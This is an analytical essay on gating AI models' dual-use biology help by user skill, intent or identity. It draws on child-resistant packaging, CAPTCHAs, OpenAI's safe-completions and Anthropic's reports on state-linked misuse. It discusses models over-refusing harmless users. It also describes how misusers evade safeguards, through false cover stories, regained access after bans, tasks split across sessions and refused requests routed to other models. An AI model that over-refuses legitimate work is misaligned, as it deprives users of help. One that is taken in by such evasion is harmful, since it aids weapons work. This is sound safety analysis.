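Suppose 100,000 benign users ask a model about laboratory virology, 60,000 of them novices and 40,000 experts. Ten malicious users also ask, nine novices and one expert. A perfect skill gate stops every novice and no experts, so it lets through 40 per cent of the benign users (its pass rate) and 10 per cent of the malicious users (its leak rate).

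A leak rate of 10 per cent can make a gate look more protective than it is, because it measures how many malicious users get through, not how dangerous they are. Suppose that one of ten malicious users is an expert with a 1 in 10 chance of carrying out an attack, that the other nine are novices who each have a 1 in 1,000 chance with the model's help, and that anyone the gate stops gives up. Without the gate, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.109, and the expert accounts for 0.1 of that. If the gate stops all nine novices but not the expert, it removes only about 8 per cent of the expected attacks.

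If the model's help instead gives each novice a 1 in 20 chance, the expected number of attacks without the gate is 0.55. Novices account for 0.45 of that, so the gate removes about 82 per cent of the danger. A skill gate is therefore most justified when a model greatly improves novices' chances, but that is also when benign novices lose the most useful help.

Measuring how much AI helps novices can settle only part of this question. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* points out that states and other well-resourced groups may gain less from AI in relative terms because they are already capable, but that even a modest improvement could matter more in absolute terms when they combine it with specialist staff and advanced equipment. Insiders are a further problem because they can bypass verification and monitoring as well as safeguards that rely on attackers lacking skill.

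### Child-resistant packaging

US regulators have measured both the pass rate and the leak rate of a much older safeguard that relies on a lack of skill, the child-resistant package. The pass rate is the share of adults who can open the package, and the leak rate is the share of children who can, though the children are not malicious.

The Poison Prevention Packaging Act of 1970 requires packaging that is significantly difficult for children under five to open and "not difficult for normal adults to use properly". The federal Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) sets the tests. CPSC's *Requirements for the Special Packaging of Household Substances* (1995) describes the original child test, which used 200 children aged 42 to 51 months. Testers gave pairs of children a package and five minutes to open it. They then showed the children how it worked, told those who had not used their teeth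 that they could, and gave them five more minutes. For the package to pass, at least 85 per cent of the children had to fail to open it before the demonstration, and at least 80 per cent had to have failed by the end.

The demonstration matters because it tests whether the package still stops children who have been shown how to open it. A package that stopped children only because they had never seen one opened would not protect them for long in a home where adults open it every day.

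In the adult test, 100 people aged 18 to 45 had five minutes each, and 90 per cent had to succeed. A package that barely met both limits, with a 90 per cent pass rate and a 20 per cent leak rate, would have a *d* of about 2.1.

The adult test left out the people who struggled most. In CPSC's tests, the two packages that were hardest to open passed with scores of 95.3 and 92.5 per cent among people aged 18 to 45, but scored 76.3 and 76.0 per cent among people aged 61 to 75. Up to 44 per cent of the older group could not open some packages that met the standard. In the younger group, between 22 and 64 per cent called the packages difficult to use, depending on the type.

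Some people bypassed child-resistant caps because they found them difficult to use. CPSC cites a survey of about 3,000 consumers, some of whom had left caps off, moved the contents to another container or replaced the cap with an ordinary one. In each of these groups, between 42 and 59 per cent gave difficulty as the reason. In a separate study of young children who had swallowed medicines by accident, 17 per cent of the medicines had come in child-resistant packaging that nobody had properly secured.

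A safeguard that turns away too many legitimate users can lead them to remove it, and then it stops hardly anyone. For example, according to the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), a package that is open or has an ordinary cap stops fewer than 9 per cent of children. Similarly, a harmless user whom one AI model refuses can switch to another with weaker safeguards. The threshold model leaves out these effects because it treats the pass rate and the leak rate as results of a test that everyone has to take.

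In 1995 CPSC replaced the younger adults in its test panels with older ones for most products. It first announced a panel aged 60 to 75, but chose ages 50 to 70 for the final rule to reduce the burden on manufacturers. Its earlier tests suggested that the hardest packages would fail with either panel. Adults had to open a package within five minutes, then open and properly close one within a minute. The commission reasoned that a package older people could manage would also be easier for everyone else.

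Some manufacturers objected that older people were not the "normal adults" the law had in mind, and that the change would improve convenience rather than safety. They also argued that easier packages would let in more children. This last objection would have been right if the two groups' abilities had been fixed, because a lower threshold lets in more of both. But the commission's tests of redesigned packages found that 95 to 99 per cent of people aged 60 to 75 could use them, while 97 to 100 per cent of children could not. Even at the lower ends of those ranges, *d* is about 3.5.

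The redesign improved both rates because it changed the ability needed to open the package. A cap that takes strength to open is a poor way to separate children from older adults, since many older adults are weak. CPSC considered one aerosol design promising, though it had seen no test results. The design places the button in a narrow recess that an adult's finger can reach but a child's cannot, so older adults are at no disadvantage.

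The limits remain in force, and CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs* gives the same figures of 85 and 80 per cent for children and 90 per cent for adults. Manufacturers of most regulated products may also sell one size in ordinary packaging if they label it for households without young children and offer popular sizes in child-resistant packaging. This option does not cover prescription drugs, but patients can ask for an ordinary container.

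This exemption gives adults who cannot open child-resistant packages another way to get their medicine, and it works because toddlers do not buy medicine. An AI company that exempted anyone who asked would also exempt attackers. Unlike children, attackers can also recruit accomplices and buy tools, so the success of the 1995 redesign is a hopeful precedent only for the part of the problem that better measurement can solve.

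### CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs, are a skill gate, and the programs they target have improved. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart" (Capelouto, 2026, *AI agents hate CAPTCHA, too*). The gate depends on programs lacking an ability that people have, such as reading distorted text or recognising objects in photographs.

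In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023) had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds used on popular websites and compared the results with the accuracy that earlier research had reported for programs.

| Type of CAPTCHA | Accuracy of people | Accuracy of programs |
|---|---|---|
| Clicking a box (reCAPTCHA) | 71–85% | 100% |
| Distorted text | 50–84% | 99.8% |
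| Choosing images (reCAPTCHA) | 81% | 85% |
| Choosing images (hCAPTCHA) | 71–81% | 98% |

The comparison is imperfect because the programs and the people solved different puzzles. For distorted text, Searles and colleagues also had no record of the correct answers, so they measured how often participants agreed with each other. Ignoring capitalization raised agreement to between 73 and 93 per cent, still well below the programs' accuracy. Programs were also faster on most of the puzzle types with available figures.

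When programs do better than people, *d* is negative, and a stricter threshold makes the problem worse. Any threshold that stops half of the programs stops more than half of the people. People's accuracy on the hCAPTCHA puzzles fell from 81.4 per cent on the easy setting to 70.6 per cent on the difficult one. Older participants took longer on average, as they had with medicine bottles. In a follow-up study, 174 of the 574 people who started quit partway through, even though they were being paid.

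Some attackers used people instead of programs to solve CAPTCHAs. Searles and colleagues describe "CAPTCHA farms", sweatshop-like businesses that pay people to solve the puzzles. A website could tell that someone was able to solve the puzzle, but not who they were or why they were solving it.

AI agents built for general use are less reliable than these specialised programs. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on ten types of interactive CAPTCHA. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, solved 90 per cent of the basic versions but only 62 per cent of harder ones. Scores were lower when the test also checked how each model moved and clicked. On the eight types that allowed this check, Opus 4.6 fell from 88 to about 24 per cent, and the highest score was 45 per cent, by Gemini 3.1 Pro. *HLL* gives no comparable results for people, so the size of any remaining human advantage is unclear.

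Newer models can still struggle with CAPTCHAs. *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* (Schneier, 2026) discusses a powerful Claude model that tried to find the odd shape out in a set of images and hesitated so long that the puzzle expired. One such failure is weak evidence about models in general, and it offers websites little protection because an attacker can use whichever program or person solves the puzzle best.

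Google has largely stopped relying on puzzles for reCAPTCHA, the most common CAPTCHA. Searles and colleagues cite a survey of 15.2 million websites with CAPTCHAs, 97.3 per cent of which used it. In April 2026, *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA* (Zhen, 2026) announced that reCAPTCHA would become part of a broader service. For most users, checks in the background replace the puzzles. When the service suspects fraud by an AI agent, a website can ask for a human to respond to a QR code. Google describes this challenge as resistant to AI and says it should make automated fraud uneconomic, a more modest aim than making it impossible.

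Roy (2026), in *How Google Cloud Fraud Defense Leverages AI/ML to Protect The Internet*, attributes the change to computer vision, which now lets attackers identify traffic lights easily. The service instead combines many signals, including a device's reputation and a visitor's behavior over several sessions, into a single score. Each website chooses the score below which it will act. Google adjusts the scores as its models change, so a website with a fixed threshold can expect its false positive rate to stay the same. This is a commercial use of the threshold model, although Roy does not publish the error rates.

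Combining signals can reduce overlap without requiring more of honest users, although a signal adds nothing if the two groups do not differ on it. If nine independent signals each separate the groups by 1 standard deviation, their sum separates them by 3, because the difference between the averages grows ninefold while the spread grows only threefold. In the earlier example, that would raise the pass rate from 26 to 91 per cent. The gain is smaller in practice because real signals are seldom independent. For example, a visitor's device and behaviour may both look suspicious for the same reason.

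Google's new service no longer treats every program as an intruder. Its customers may want to admit an AI shopping assistant and turn away a human fraudster, but a puzzle that perfectly separated people from programs would do the opposite.

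## Gating by intent

An intent gate screens the users of an AI model by what they are trying to do. If it worked, it would avoid the main fault of a skill gate, which can't distinguish a biology student from a malicious novice because both have the same abilities.

### Actual, stated and inferred intent

Safeguards cannot observe a user's purpose directly, so they have to infer it. The narrowest evidence is the wording of a single request. Users may also state a purpose, such as coursework or vaccine research. The rest of the conversation adds context, since a question about failed virus cultures looks more suspicious after ten questions about spreading disease than after ten about vaccines. The broadest evidence is an account's activity over weeks or months, including the subjects the user keeps returning to.

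Actual intent is what a person means to do with an answer. Stated intent is what the person tells the model they mean to do. Inferred intent is the estimate that a classifier, a model or a human investigator makes from the evidence. A gate can act only on inferred intent, so it fails if a malicious user lies convincingly or if it misreads an honest user.

Small changes in wording can decide whether a model answers a request. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes two requests to OpenAI's o3 model for the same technical information about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. o3 fully answered the one that read like an engineering exercise and refused the one that opened more bluntly. Neither user mentioned wanting to hurt anyone, and the material is common in fireworks. The model's estimate of intent changed with the phrasing, although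 the information would have been equally useful to an attacker in both cases.

### Why a stated purpose is weak evidence

A user's account of why they need an answer is usually what economists call "cheap talk", a message that is as easy to send when false as when true. An attacker can type "I am a vaccine researcher" as easily as a vaccine researcher can, and a chatbot cannot visit the laboratory or call the employer to check. Wybitul makes this objection to intent gates in general.

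Some questions contain no clue to the user's intent. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) wrote 45 questions that each fitted both a harmless and a harmful motive for *Let Them Down Easy!*, a study of how people react to refusals. One is a request for classic jokes, which the user might want for a coffee-table book or as raw material for insults. A gate that receives only the question has a *d* of 0, because users with either motive send identical text.

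People who use AI for weapons work have given false accounts of themselves. Anthropic's September 2026 report describes a user who drafted specifications for an anti-torpedo weapon while posing as a US defence manufacturer. Anthropic thinks the user was associated with a Chinese manufacturer that hoped to supply China's navy. In another case, a procurement manager in Moscow sought German-made instruments for a Russian customer, supposedly for civilian biomedical work. In briefings to a director, also written with Claude, the manager described the purchasing efforts as a way around European trade controls.

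An admission of harmful intent is much better evidence, because few harmless people make one. Suppose a model has 10 million users, and 100 of them are malicious. Ten of the 100 openly say that they want to hurt people. Ten harmless users write something that looks the same, perhaps as a joke or for a story. A gate that refuses all 20 users blocks one harmless user for each attacker it stops, compared with about 9,200 for the best gate in the earlier table. But it misses the other 90 attackers.

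So a developer can reasonably refuse people who declare a harmful purpose while giving no extra help to people who declare a good one. OpenAI's newer safety training comes close to this.

### From judging the user to judging the answer

OpenAI had trained earlier models to either answer a request fully or refuse it, largely according to the user's apparent intent. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, it introduced "safe-completions", which focus instead on the harm an answer could do. The model is meant to be as useful as it can without breaking the safety policy.

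The training has two main stages. In the first, the model learns from examples that reason about a written policy and then choose between a full answer, a limited answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the second stage, the model practises on safety-related requests, and other models score each answer for helpfulness (*h*) and safety (*s*), both from 0 to 1. The reward is the product of the two:

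Reward = *h* × *s*

In a made-up example, a complete answer to a dangerous question scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, for a reward of 0. A bare refusal scores 0.1 and 1, for a reward of 0.1. A general answer scores 0.6 and 1, for a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to prefer it. Adding a few risky specifics to that answer raises helpfulness to 0.8 but lowers safety to 0.5, which cuts the reward to 0.4. The helpfulness score also counts indirect help, such as a clear explanation or a safer way to reach the user's goal.

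OpenAI rewrote its policy on wrongdoing to match. The test used to be whether a user was seeking advice or instructions for something illicit, and is now whether the answer would provide "meaningful facilitation", which means materially lowering the barrier to a harmful act. Step-by-step guidance, troubleshooting, sensitive data and ideas can all count. But a question about how car thieves work, for example, may receive a broad overview of well-known methods.

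Intent still matters only when a user clearly expresses a wish to do harm. The model should then refuse even general information that the policy would otherwise allow. In the policy as Yuan and colleagues describe it, stating a good purpose does not get a user information that the model would otherwise refuse.

OpenAI researchers compared refusal training with safe-completions in two pairs of models. The first pair differed only in safety training. The second pair was o3, which had refusal training, and the reasoning version of GPT-5, which had safe-completions but also differed from o3 in many other ways. The main test used about 9,000 safety-related prompts from real ChatGPT traffic. Each model answered every prompt four times, and an AI grader judged the answers. In a separate test on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, human reviewers compared answers without seeing OpenAI's policy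 or knowing which model had written them.

| Measure | Refusal training | Safe-completions |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that reviewers considered safe (matched pair) | 87% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which reviewers found the answer more helpful (matched pair) | 30% | 53% |
| Answers that reviewers considered safe (o3 and GPT-5) | 85% | 90% |
| Comparisons in which reviewers found the answer more helpful (o3 and GPT-5) | 32% | 56% |
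| Unsafe biology answers with moderate or high potential harm (o3 and GPT-5) | 42.7% | 14.7% |

On the main set of prompts, safe-completions made the matched model safer on dual-use requests and about equally safe on harmless and malicious ones. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use requests and 10 points on malicious ones. The matched model with safe-completions did slightly worse on malicious requests about illicit acts. Yuan and colleagues think the additional failures were mostly less serious. This is plausible, since a model that says more has more chances to reveal slightly too much.

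The biology results are less clear than they appear in the table. On 620 prompts, the matched models were equally safe, and safe-completions raised helpfulness by about half a point on a four-point scale. GPT-5 was both safer and more helpful than o3, but some of that improvement may come from other differences between the two models. The best-supported conclusion is that OpenAI could make its biology answers more useful without making them more dangerous.

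Users seem to like this approach. Zheng and colleagues asked 480 participants to imagine a harmless or harmful motive and showed them prepared chatbot answers. The motive hardly affected how they felt about the answers. General information without usable detail reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Zheng and colleagues conclude that developers should concentrate on writing better refusals rather than detecting intent. Their study measures satisfaction, though, and participants liked full answers best even when they imagined a harmful motive. It is evidence of how much refusals bother harmless users, but provides little evidence about safety.

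Other developers of safety methods have also moved towards judging the answer. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes this trend but takes a middle position. It keeps the boundary between requests a model refuses and those it answers, and makes the refusals more constructive.

### Whether a general answer is still a skill gate

A model trained in this way might give the same general answer to everyone who asks why a virus culture failed. For such questions, OpenAI has replaced an intent gate with knowledge friction, which has been its default for dual-use biology since June 2025. The new gate depends on what users already know rather than what they say about themselves.

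A defender of safe-completions could point out that experts often gain little from an answer in their own specialty when they can fill its gaps. Experts who need an overview of a neighbouring field may gain more, because they can learn from a general answer which details to look up. Experts may also want help that doesn't involve much detail, such as choosing between research plans or interpreting results. OpenAI's policy could apply to some of this help, because it lists ideas among the things that can facilitate harm.

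The policy's test is whether an answer lowers a barrier, and barriers differ between people. A list of promising research directions may be useless to a novice but save an expert months of work. If the model judges its answer by how much it would help a novice, it may give experts too much help.

The objection shows that safe-completions can't replace knowing who the user is, but not that refusal training was better. When o3 answered the neutrally worded request in full, it gave details that anyone could have used, including malicious novices. A general answer would at least have stopped some of those novices. To test the objection directly, researchers could give novices and experts the same general answers and measure how much further each group gets on a realistic but harmless task. Yuan and colleagues graded the text of single answers, so their results can't show how much a skilled reader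 would gain from one answer or a long series of them.

### Five cases in biology

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes five cases in which the working scientists mentioned earlier used Claude for biological research that could have supported weapons development. Anthropic banned the accounts it found but does not accuse the scientists of intending harm.

| Purpose of the work | Institution | Outcome |
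|---|---|---|
| Grant application for research that could make chikungunya virus more harmful | Military research institute, apparently with civilian researchers | The classifier blocked the requests, but related work continued after the bans |
| Research on how bird flu adapts to mammals | A credible research setting outside the United States | The classifier kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
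| Grant application on how orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | State-associated infectious disease laboratory | Claude Opus 5 drafted the application in about an hour |
| Catalogue and design of molecules based on venoms, with the aim of finding new medicines | State-supported research programme | The classifier let most of the work proceed |
| Computer redesign of toxins, described largely as medical research | National public research programme | The classifier let most of the work proceed |

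Chikungunya is a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for weeks or longer. The application in the first case proposed altering the virus in ways that could help vaccine makers or make it more dangerous. Its text suggested civilian research. Anthropic investigated further because of the combination of the subject and the military institute, even though the classifier had blocked every exchange. The scientists had reached Claude through a service whose operators regained access within days of the ban. Claude later helped edit papers or similar material from the project, which described the changes to the virus mainly as a loss of function. That description could be accurate science or careful wording, and it isn't possible to tell which from the text alone.

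In the bird flu case, the researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic estimates that the models provided limited uplift, mostly clerical help with data analysis and help with study ideas and designs. A rule against detailed instructions might allow this kind of broad assistance. The classifier did reduce the quality of the help by limiting the researcher to models that could not do expert-level biology.

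The orthopoxvirus application passed because it aimed to weaken a virus by removing one of its genes. That purpose looked reassuring and was probably sincere, but knowing which genes protect a virus from the immune system is equally useful to someone who wants to preserve or strengthen that protection.

Anthropic says the classifier let the venom and toxin projects through "by design". The company had built it to keep novices from learning how to make known biological weapons with potentially catastrophic effects. These scientists were not novices, and they were working on new molecules. Anthropic now had reason to worry about a group of people the classifier was not designed to stop. These cases make it hard to regard safeguards against novices as a general defence against biological misuse.

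### Disagreement about what the scientists intended

Anthropic's investigators had much more information than a classifier does, including whole conversations and links between accounts, but they still could not determine the purpose of the research. "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised," Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told Volz in the New York Times report *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*. Klein added that he found it concerning for a military institution to do such work.

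Outside experts disagreed sharply about the cases. Andrew Weber, a former US assistant secretary of defense who read the report before its release, called them "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using AI. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Gounder (*Anthropic report*, 2026) that nobody could tell from the evidence whether the research was connected to a weapons programme. He pointed out that all the pathogens currently threaten public health somewhere, and that the US military also sponsors infectious disease research to protect its troops.

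Even the users' efforts to avoid detection are ambiguous. Koblentz said that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons programme, but scientists might also evade regional blocks to get the best tools for their careers. To judge the research, he would want to know about the scientists' publications, institutions and funding, and whether the country had an active weapons programme. Very little of this appears in a conversation with a chatbot.

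Koblentz's caution fits the published evidence better than Weber's certainty. Weber may be right about some of the cases, but the evidence in the report consists of military or state links and dual-use subjects, which many harmless projects also have.

Anthropic also examined a broader sample, covering 30 days of activity associated with what it calls "adversarial state institutions", and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some had notable dual-use potential, and Gounder notes that the company did not say how many. Anthropic chose this population because of its affiliations, so worrying projects should be far more common in it than among users in general. If most of the work was harmless even there, a gate that treated such an affiliation as proof of malicious intent would mainly stop ordinary scientists.

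### The argument that a classifier is not enough

Anthropic concludes from these cases that a classifier alone cannot both enable the benefits of advanced biology and prevent the harm. It argues that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in highly technical dual-use work. A vaccine developer and a weapons developer may send the same request, and a classifier that reads only the request has to treat them alike.

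The argument is sound for identical requests, and a better classifier would not change that. It is weaker for whole projects, because people with different aims will eventually ask different things. The investigators found signs across messages over time that no single message contained, though those signs were not conclusive.

Anthropic goes on to say that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological abilities is through trusted access programmes. This conclusion needs further argument, because a company that can't infer intent could also withhold the abilities from everyone. The scientists in these cases also worked at real institutions, so checking their credentials would not have been enough to decide which of them to trust.

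Anthropic has a commercial interest in arguing that its most powerful tools belong in trusted access programmes, because it sells access to its models and already runs such programmes. In the same report, it accuses rival developers in China of copying Claude without permission, which gives it another reason to draw attention to people who evade its regional blocks. But it also discloses that Claude assisted several of the projects and that one group returned soon after its ban. Anthropic would have had little reason to publish these unflattering details if it had wanted only to advertise its safeguards.

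Outsiders cannot inspect the cases. Anthropic withheld the names of the institutions and countries, along with specific agents and techniques, partly because identifying scientists who may be innocent could endanger them. Volz reports that Weber and Susan Monarez, a former director of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, reviewed the report before publication, but that is not the same as examining the conversations behind it. Gounder also points out that one service sent another company's model requests that Claude had refused, and that Anthropic did not say which model it was or whether it answered.

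No US policy requires such examinations either. Tom Inglesby, who directs the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, gave Anthropic credit for finding and publishing the cases but stressed that its efforts were voluntary.

### Biopreparat and sincere researchers

Even a gate that detected every user's intent correctly might have let through much of the research in the Soviet biological weapons programme. The Soviet Union set up Biopreparat in the early 1970s, around the time it signed the treaty that bans such weapons. FAS's *Biopreparat* describes it as a civilian drug and vaccine company that served as a cover for weapons work. It had some forty research and production facilities, and its staff divided their efforts about evenly between new weapons and cures or antidotes.

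According to Anthropic, most of Biopreparat's thousands of researchers assumed that they were doing basic or defensive research. If a Biopreparat scientist had told a chatbot that the work was for a vaccine, the statement could have been sincere. Stated, actual and inferred intent could all have matched, and the work could still have contributed to a weapon.

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, explains how this was possible. The Soviet Union compartmentalised all its secret programmes to an extreme degree and classified the biological programme even more highly than the nuclear one. Biopreparat's employees, including managers, lacked the clearance to learn about high-level decisions on biological weapons. Some learned part of the story only from military scientists who talked while working or relaxing with them.

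The history is more complicated than Anthropic's brief account of it. Zilinskas and the arms control scholar Milton Leitenberg interviewed scientists who had worked in secret weapons laboratories and found that all of them had attended briefings by the KGB, the Soviet security service. The KGB told them that the United States was developing biological weapons and that the Soviet Union had to do the same. These scientists evidently knew that the work had an offensive side, but some may have considered it justified and could have honestly said "I am protecting my country" while making a weapon.

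Anthropic bases part of its account on Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected to the United States in 1992 and later told his story in *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999). He described scientists who learned the real purpose of their work only after promotion to an inner circle. Some of his claims are open to doubt. The Los Angeles Times (2007) quoted a critic who said Alibek sometimes lacked direct knowledge of things he claimed had happened, such as work on combining viruses. His account of how Biopreparat controlled information is more credible, because he helped run the organisation and Zilinskas describes similar secrecy.

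The intentions of a project's sponsors and managers may also determine what happens to the results. Leitenberg reached a similar conclusion in 1970, when he studied whether research could be identified as offensive or defensive from its features. In *The Question of Offensive/Defensive Distinctions in Biological Weapons Related Research*, he recalls deciding that such distinctions were perhaps possible, but that people's judgements depended largely on what they knew or suspected about the national programme behind the research. He called this the programme's "intent" and acknowledged that the reasoning was circular. An observer who already distrusts a country sees its research as offensive, then treats the research as evidence of offensive intent.

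The Biological Weapons Convention also depends on purpose. It prohibits agents "of types and in quantities" that have no peaceful or protective justification, and its main article does not mention research. In 1969 the US limited its own programme to defensive purposes, but allowed research into offensive aspects needed to plan a defence. A loyal employee of a defensive programme might therefore ask a model the same questions as an attacker.

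Anthropic suggests that some researchers who use its models may also not know what their work is for, though it offers no evidence that this happened in any of the five cases. If it did, questioning the users more carefully would not have helped, because a scientist looking for a painkiller can't disclose a sponsor's interest in a weapon without knowing about it.

### Open malice and patterns over time

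Intent gates are most useful against people who reveal what they want, and some people do. Yuan and colleagues took prompts from ChatGPT traffic and found enough with stated or strongly implied harmful intent to analyse separately, although the AI system that labelled the prompts tended to classify ambiguous requests as malicious. Refusing someone who announces a plan to blow up a building has almost no effect on other users.

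Anthropic regards open malice as a sign that a person is not very sophisticated. If so, a safeguard that refuses people who reveal harmful intent relies partly on attackers lacking the skill to hide it. The safeguard may still stop many of the malicious novices whom a model would help most. But hiding intent is much easier to learn than laboratory work, and a single refusal may be enough to teach someone to do it.

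A false story can hide the purpose of a single question, but it is harder to maintain over a long project, because the model has to work on the real problem and that work can reveal the purpose. A Chinese user built software with Claude to plan attacks on radar and air defences, and midway through the project changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan. A group in Russia developed software for a drone swarm, and its demonstrations repeatedly used the same strike point in a region of Ukraine where fighting was taking place. In both cases, the targets revealed what the software was for without anyone having to admit it.

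Other purposes become visible only when someone looks at many exchanges together. Anthropic found that users in Yemen had divided work on guided weapons between separate sessions, so that none showed the whole plan. The Moscow procurement manager's requests for prices, documents and suppliers each looked mundane. A network of more than 20 dating apps told people they were meeting humans but used thousands of AI personas to talk to them. The instructions to Claude resembled ordinary role-play, and no single conversation showed the fraud.

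Evidence from messages can add up like the independent signals in the previous section. Suppose a single message separates benign and malicious users by only 0.3 standard deviations, and the leak rate is held at 5 per cent. A gate that used one message would let through about 9 per cent of benign users. With 100 messages that provide independent evidence of the same quality, this pass rate would rise to about 91 per cent. If the gate could use only 10 of those messages together, the pass rate would be about 24 per cent.

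The real gain will be smaller, since one consistent cover story can influence every message. But the example shows why it matters whether a developer can connect a user's sessions and accounts. Anthropic linked nine accounts to the Russian drone group, and eight of them contained only ordinary freelance work.

Intelligence agencies have combined weak signs in a similar way. In 1993 a US military medical intelligence centre listed 40 characteristics that could help distinguish a biological weapons facility from a legitimate one. They covered funding, staff, building design, technical features, safety and workflow. Leitenberg thought the list separated the two fairly well, at least when the legitimate facility was a commercial site such as a drug factory. Most of these signs concern an institution's behaviour and resources, which are harder to fake than a statement of purpose, but an AI company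 would be able to see few of them.

A serious disadvantage of waiting for a pattern is that the user receives help in the meantime. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests from the group in Yemen, but the group still test-fired a guided rocket. The test appears to have failed, and within hours the users returned to ask Claude why. By the time Anthropic banned them, they had built simulation software they could run without Claude. Monitoring can end a long project early, but it does little to stop a malicious expert who needs only one answer.

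Monitoring for misuse also requires developers to retain at least some data, as Anthropic argues. But some customers have good reasons to want a service that stores nothing, for example because they handle unpublished research or patients' information. A developer that agrees to this gives up most of its ability to see patterns.

Even complete records can be hard to interpret. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message that people had sent during the period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and all but 62 of the rest came from authorised testers who were trying to provoke harmful answers. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the testers' transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. About 95 per cent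 of the flagged transcripts came from people whose jobs explained them, which Anthropic could recognise because it knew who they were.

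## Gating by identity

An identity gate establishes who people are before the model answers them. So unlike a gate that reads only the request, it can treat two people differently even when they send the same words.

Suppose the gate checks whether someone asking about a failed virus culture works for a vaccine company. It lets the vaccine researcher through and stops a malicious novice with no connection to science. The biology student gets through only if the gate also accepts a university email address. A malicious expert who works at the company passes as easily as the researcher.

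### The steps of an identity gate

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program is an example of gating by identity. It reduces the blocks on vetted security professionals' work. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) introduced its current form in October. Anthropic had previously run two separate schemes. Project Glasswing gave access to Claude Mythos to organisations that secure critical software, and the other scheme loosened the safeguards on less capable models.

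Applicants first prove who they are. Individuals need a physical photo ID and may have to take a live selfie, according to Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*. Organisations give their legal name, address and registration number. This ties the account to a real person or company but doesn't establish what they do.

Anthropic then checks affiliation or credentials. A firm that wants to use Claude for authorised attacks on clients' systems can qualify with a testing accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a software flaw. A smaller firm with no such proof needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and recent evidence of client work. Anthropic prefers evidence it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and a screenshot or LinkedIn profile usually isn't enough.

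Approval gives the applicant a level of access, called a tier, and affects only computer security safeguards. An approved malware expert who asks about virology faces the same biology safeguards as before.

The account also has to stay with the people Anthropic vetted. All members must use multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They must also replace their API keys, the codes that let software use the model, at least every seven days. A key stolen at a random point in a seven-day life works for another three and a half days on average, compared with about six months for a key that lasts a year. Frequent replacement helps much less if the thief still has access to the computer and can take the next key. From 15 December 2026, even the lowest tier must stop using long-lived keys and adopt phishing-resistant authentication.

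Monitoring begins once people use the model. By default, members must let Anthropic retain their data and let its staff review automated safety flags. This can reveal someone using a stolen vetted account or a member doing something the programme doesn't allow.

Finally, Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that violates its policies. Access has no fixed term, so nobody automatically repeats the checks. If an employee leaves or moves to another team, the employer has to remove that person's access.

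### Identity as a stand-in for trustworthiness

Identity checks can establish a person's name, training and employer, but not what the person will do with an answer. Developers use them because these facts probably correlate with harmlessness. If Amodei is right that people with the training to cause great harm usually have careers to lose, a professional record is some evidence of good intentions. People also have more reason to behave well when the developer knows their name.

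Suppose a million people apply for access and ten are malicious. An identity check admits 60 per cent of the benign applicants and 10 per cent of the malicious ones, so about 600,000 benign people and one malicious person get through. The malicious share falls from 1 in 100,000 applicants to about 1 in 600,000 people admitted.

That sixfold improvement may still leave most of the danger. In the earlier example of ten malicious users, the one expert accounted for 0.1 of the 0.109 expected attacks. If the expert is the one who gets through, the identity gate removes no more of the danger than the skill gate did.

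However, an identity gate can also reduce attacks by the people it admits. Suppose the expert knows that the developer keeps records under the expert's verified name, and there is a 50 per cent chance that the expert will be deterred or caught in time. The expected number of attacks by the expert then falls from 0.1 to 0.05, which is more than five times the reduction from stopping all nine novices. These numbers are invented, but they show that monitoring can matter more than the original check when most of the danger comes from qualified people.

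### Matching checks to content, institutions and tools

Academic and policy proposals use different criteria to decide how much checking a person needs. Wybitul's scheme uses the content of the answer. Experts would sort sensitive topics into categories and choose a form of verification for each. Basic knowledge of pathogens would require no verification. Protocols for CRISPR, a gene-editing method, would require proof of identity, and the question about viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certification. Wybitul estimates that commercial identity services cost less than $2 per user.

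Wybitul distinguishes requests that a model already refuses from everyone from other requests. For the first kind, the option to verify benefits legitimate users, who can still accept the refusal if they prefer. The developer can set requirements strict enough to deter almost all adversaries. This is a good argument, but verification could still reduce safety, because the few adversaries who qualify may be the most capable.

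Verification adds a burden to requests that models now answer. Wybitul estimates that even if every question about pathogens required it, only 0.85 per cent of queries would be affected. Most users would never be asked to verify their identity, so the burden would fall mostly on a few people, such as a microbiology student who might be asked every day.

It must also be possible to split the answer into harmless and sensitive parts. Wybitul notes that the Chemical Weapons Convention lists certain chemicals and their ingredients, which suggests that experts can sometimes break a dangerous subject into components. Wybitul also acknowledges that harmless work may require some components.

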